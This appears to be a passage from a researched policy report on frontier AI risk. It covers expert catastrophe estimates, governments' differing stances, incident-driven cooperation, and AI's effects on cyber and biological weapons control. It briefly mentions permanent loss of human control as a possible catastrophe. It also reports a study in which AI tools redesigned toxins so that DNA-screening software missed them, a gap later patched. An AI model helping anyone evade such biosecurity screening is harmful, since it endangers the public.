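| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress adds about four percentage points to the median expert's estimate of the risk by 2050, and eight by 2100. These figures are close to the 5 per cent threshold in the illustration and far below the 25 per cent one. The comparison is only rough, because the survey did not ask about the risk from one country's secret project. But it suggests that the median expert's estimate would justify restraint only to a government that considered the harm of a catastrophe many times greater than the benefit of winning.

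Other estimates are higher, partly because people define catastrophe differently. Some count a permanent loss of human control as catastrophe even without mass deaths. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. At the extreme, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99 per cent or more.

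Governments disagree at least as much. The leaders who joined Finland and Norway's call in September 2026 wanted mandatory safety tests. The same month, Trump dismissed the risks as a "hoax" and called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also called himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. His government may not get fully independent advice on the risks. Staff at the US centre for AI safety have recently had to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

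Roussel and colleagues think governments are taking the risk more seriously. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Concern has grown in many countries since then. But a limit on frontier AI needs the agreement of the countries with the leading developers, and the American president rejects the premise.

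### Would a serious incident change their minds?

Brundage recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how easily they could misjudge each other. An AI accident might prompt similar cooperation. The median expert in the May–June survey gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a global one could happen.

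Tan predicts that accidents serving as "warning shots" will not slow the race, because the prize for winning would be as large as before. Those who expect warning shots to slow the race think an accident would change what governments believe about the danger, a possibility his model leaves out.

Past disasters have had mixed effects. Gas attacks in the First World War led to the Geneva Protocol, but the COVID-19 pandemic led to an agreement that does not limit risky research. Within months of the hacking of Hugging Face in 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. The hacking may have contributed to that decision, but the two governments did not limit what anyone may build. A disaster that governments could blame on a rival might even speed up the AI race.

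### Does AI make the older technologies harder to govern?

AI makes cyber weapons harder to limit by speeding up attackers' work, as the EU warned the UN in July 2026. A treaty that relied on catching a state while it prepared an attack would have less time to work.

Crime figures show the trend only roughly, and they do not measure states' arsenals. Reported American losses from cyber-enabled crime were nearly $21 billion in 2025, twice the 2022 figure. The median expert in the survey expects losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Many respondents expected AI-assisted deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages, to cause much of the increase. AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws, so faster attacks need not succeed more often.

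In biology, the main concern is that AI will give more people the knowledge to do harm. Brundage wrote in 2025 that leading companies had noticed AI beginning to make sophisticated attacks easier for small groups. The size of this effect is uncertain, because good advice does not provide laboratory skill or materials.

AI may also help people evade existing controls. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers missed many of them. An update to the software then caught most of the redesigned versions. The team did not make any of the toxins.

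Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make both fields harder to inspect, because a model built to discover drugs could help design a pathogen without any visible change at the laboratory. The US policy of July 2026 on dangerous research exempts most purely computational work, including much of this design work. Vaynman and Volpe also expect ordinary weapons to become harder to recognise. A civilian cargo ship with AI navigation could carry missiles without a crew and still look like any other cargo ship.

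Frontier AI does offer governments one new way to control these technologies. Someone who relies on a company's model to learn how to attack a network or grow a virus needs access that the company or a government can deny, unlike someone who learns from a textbook. Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two later Anthropic models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Such controls can work only while the dangerous abilities are confined to a few closed models. Brundage thinks common standards for testing and releasing models could lengthen that period and give societies time to improve their defences.
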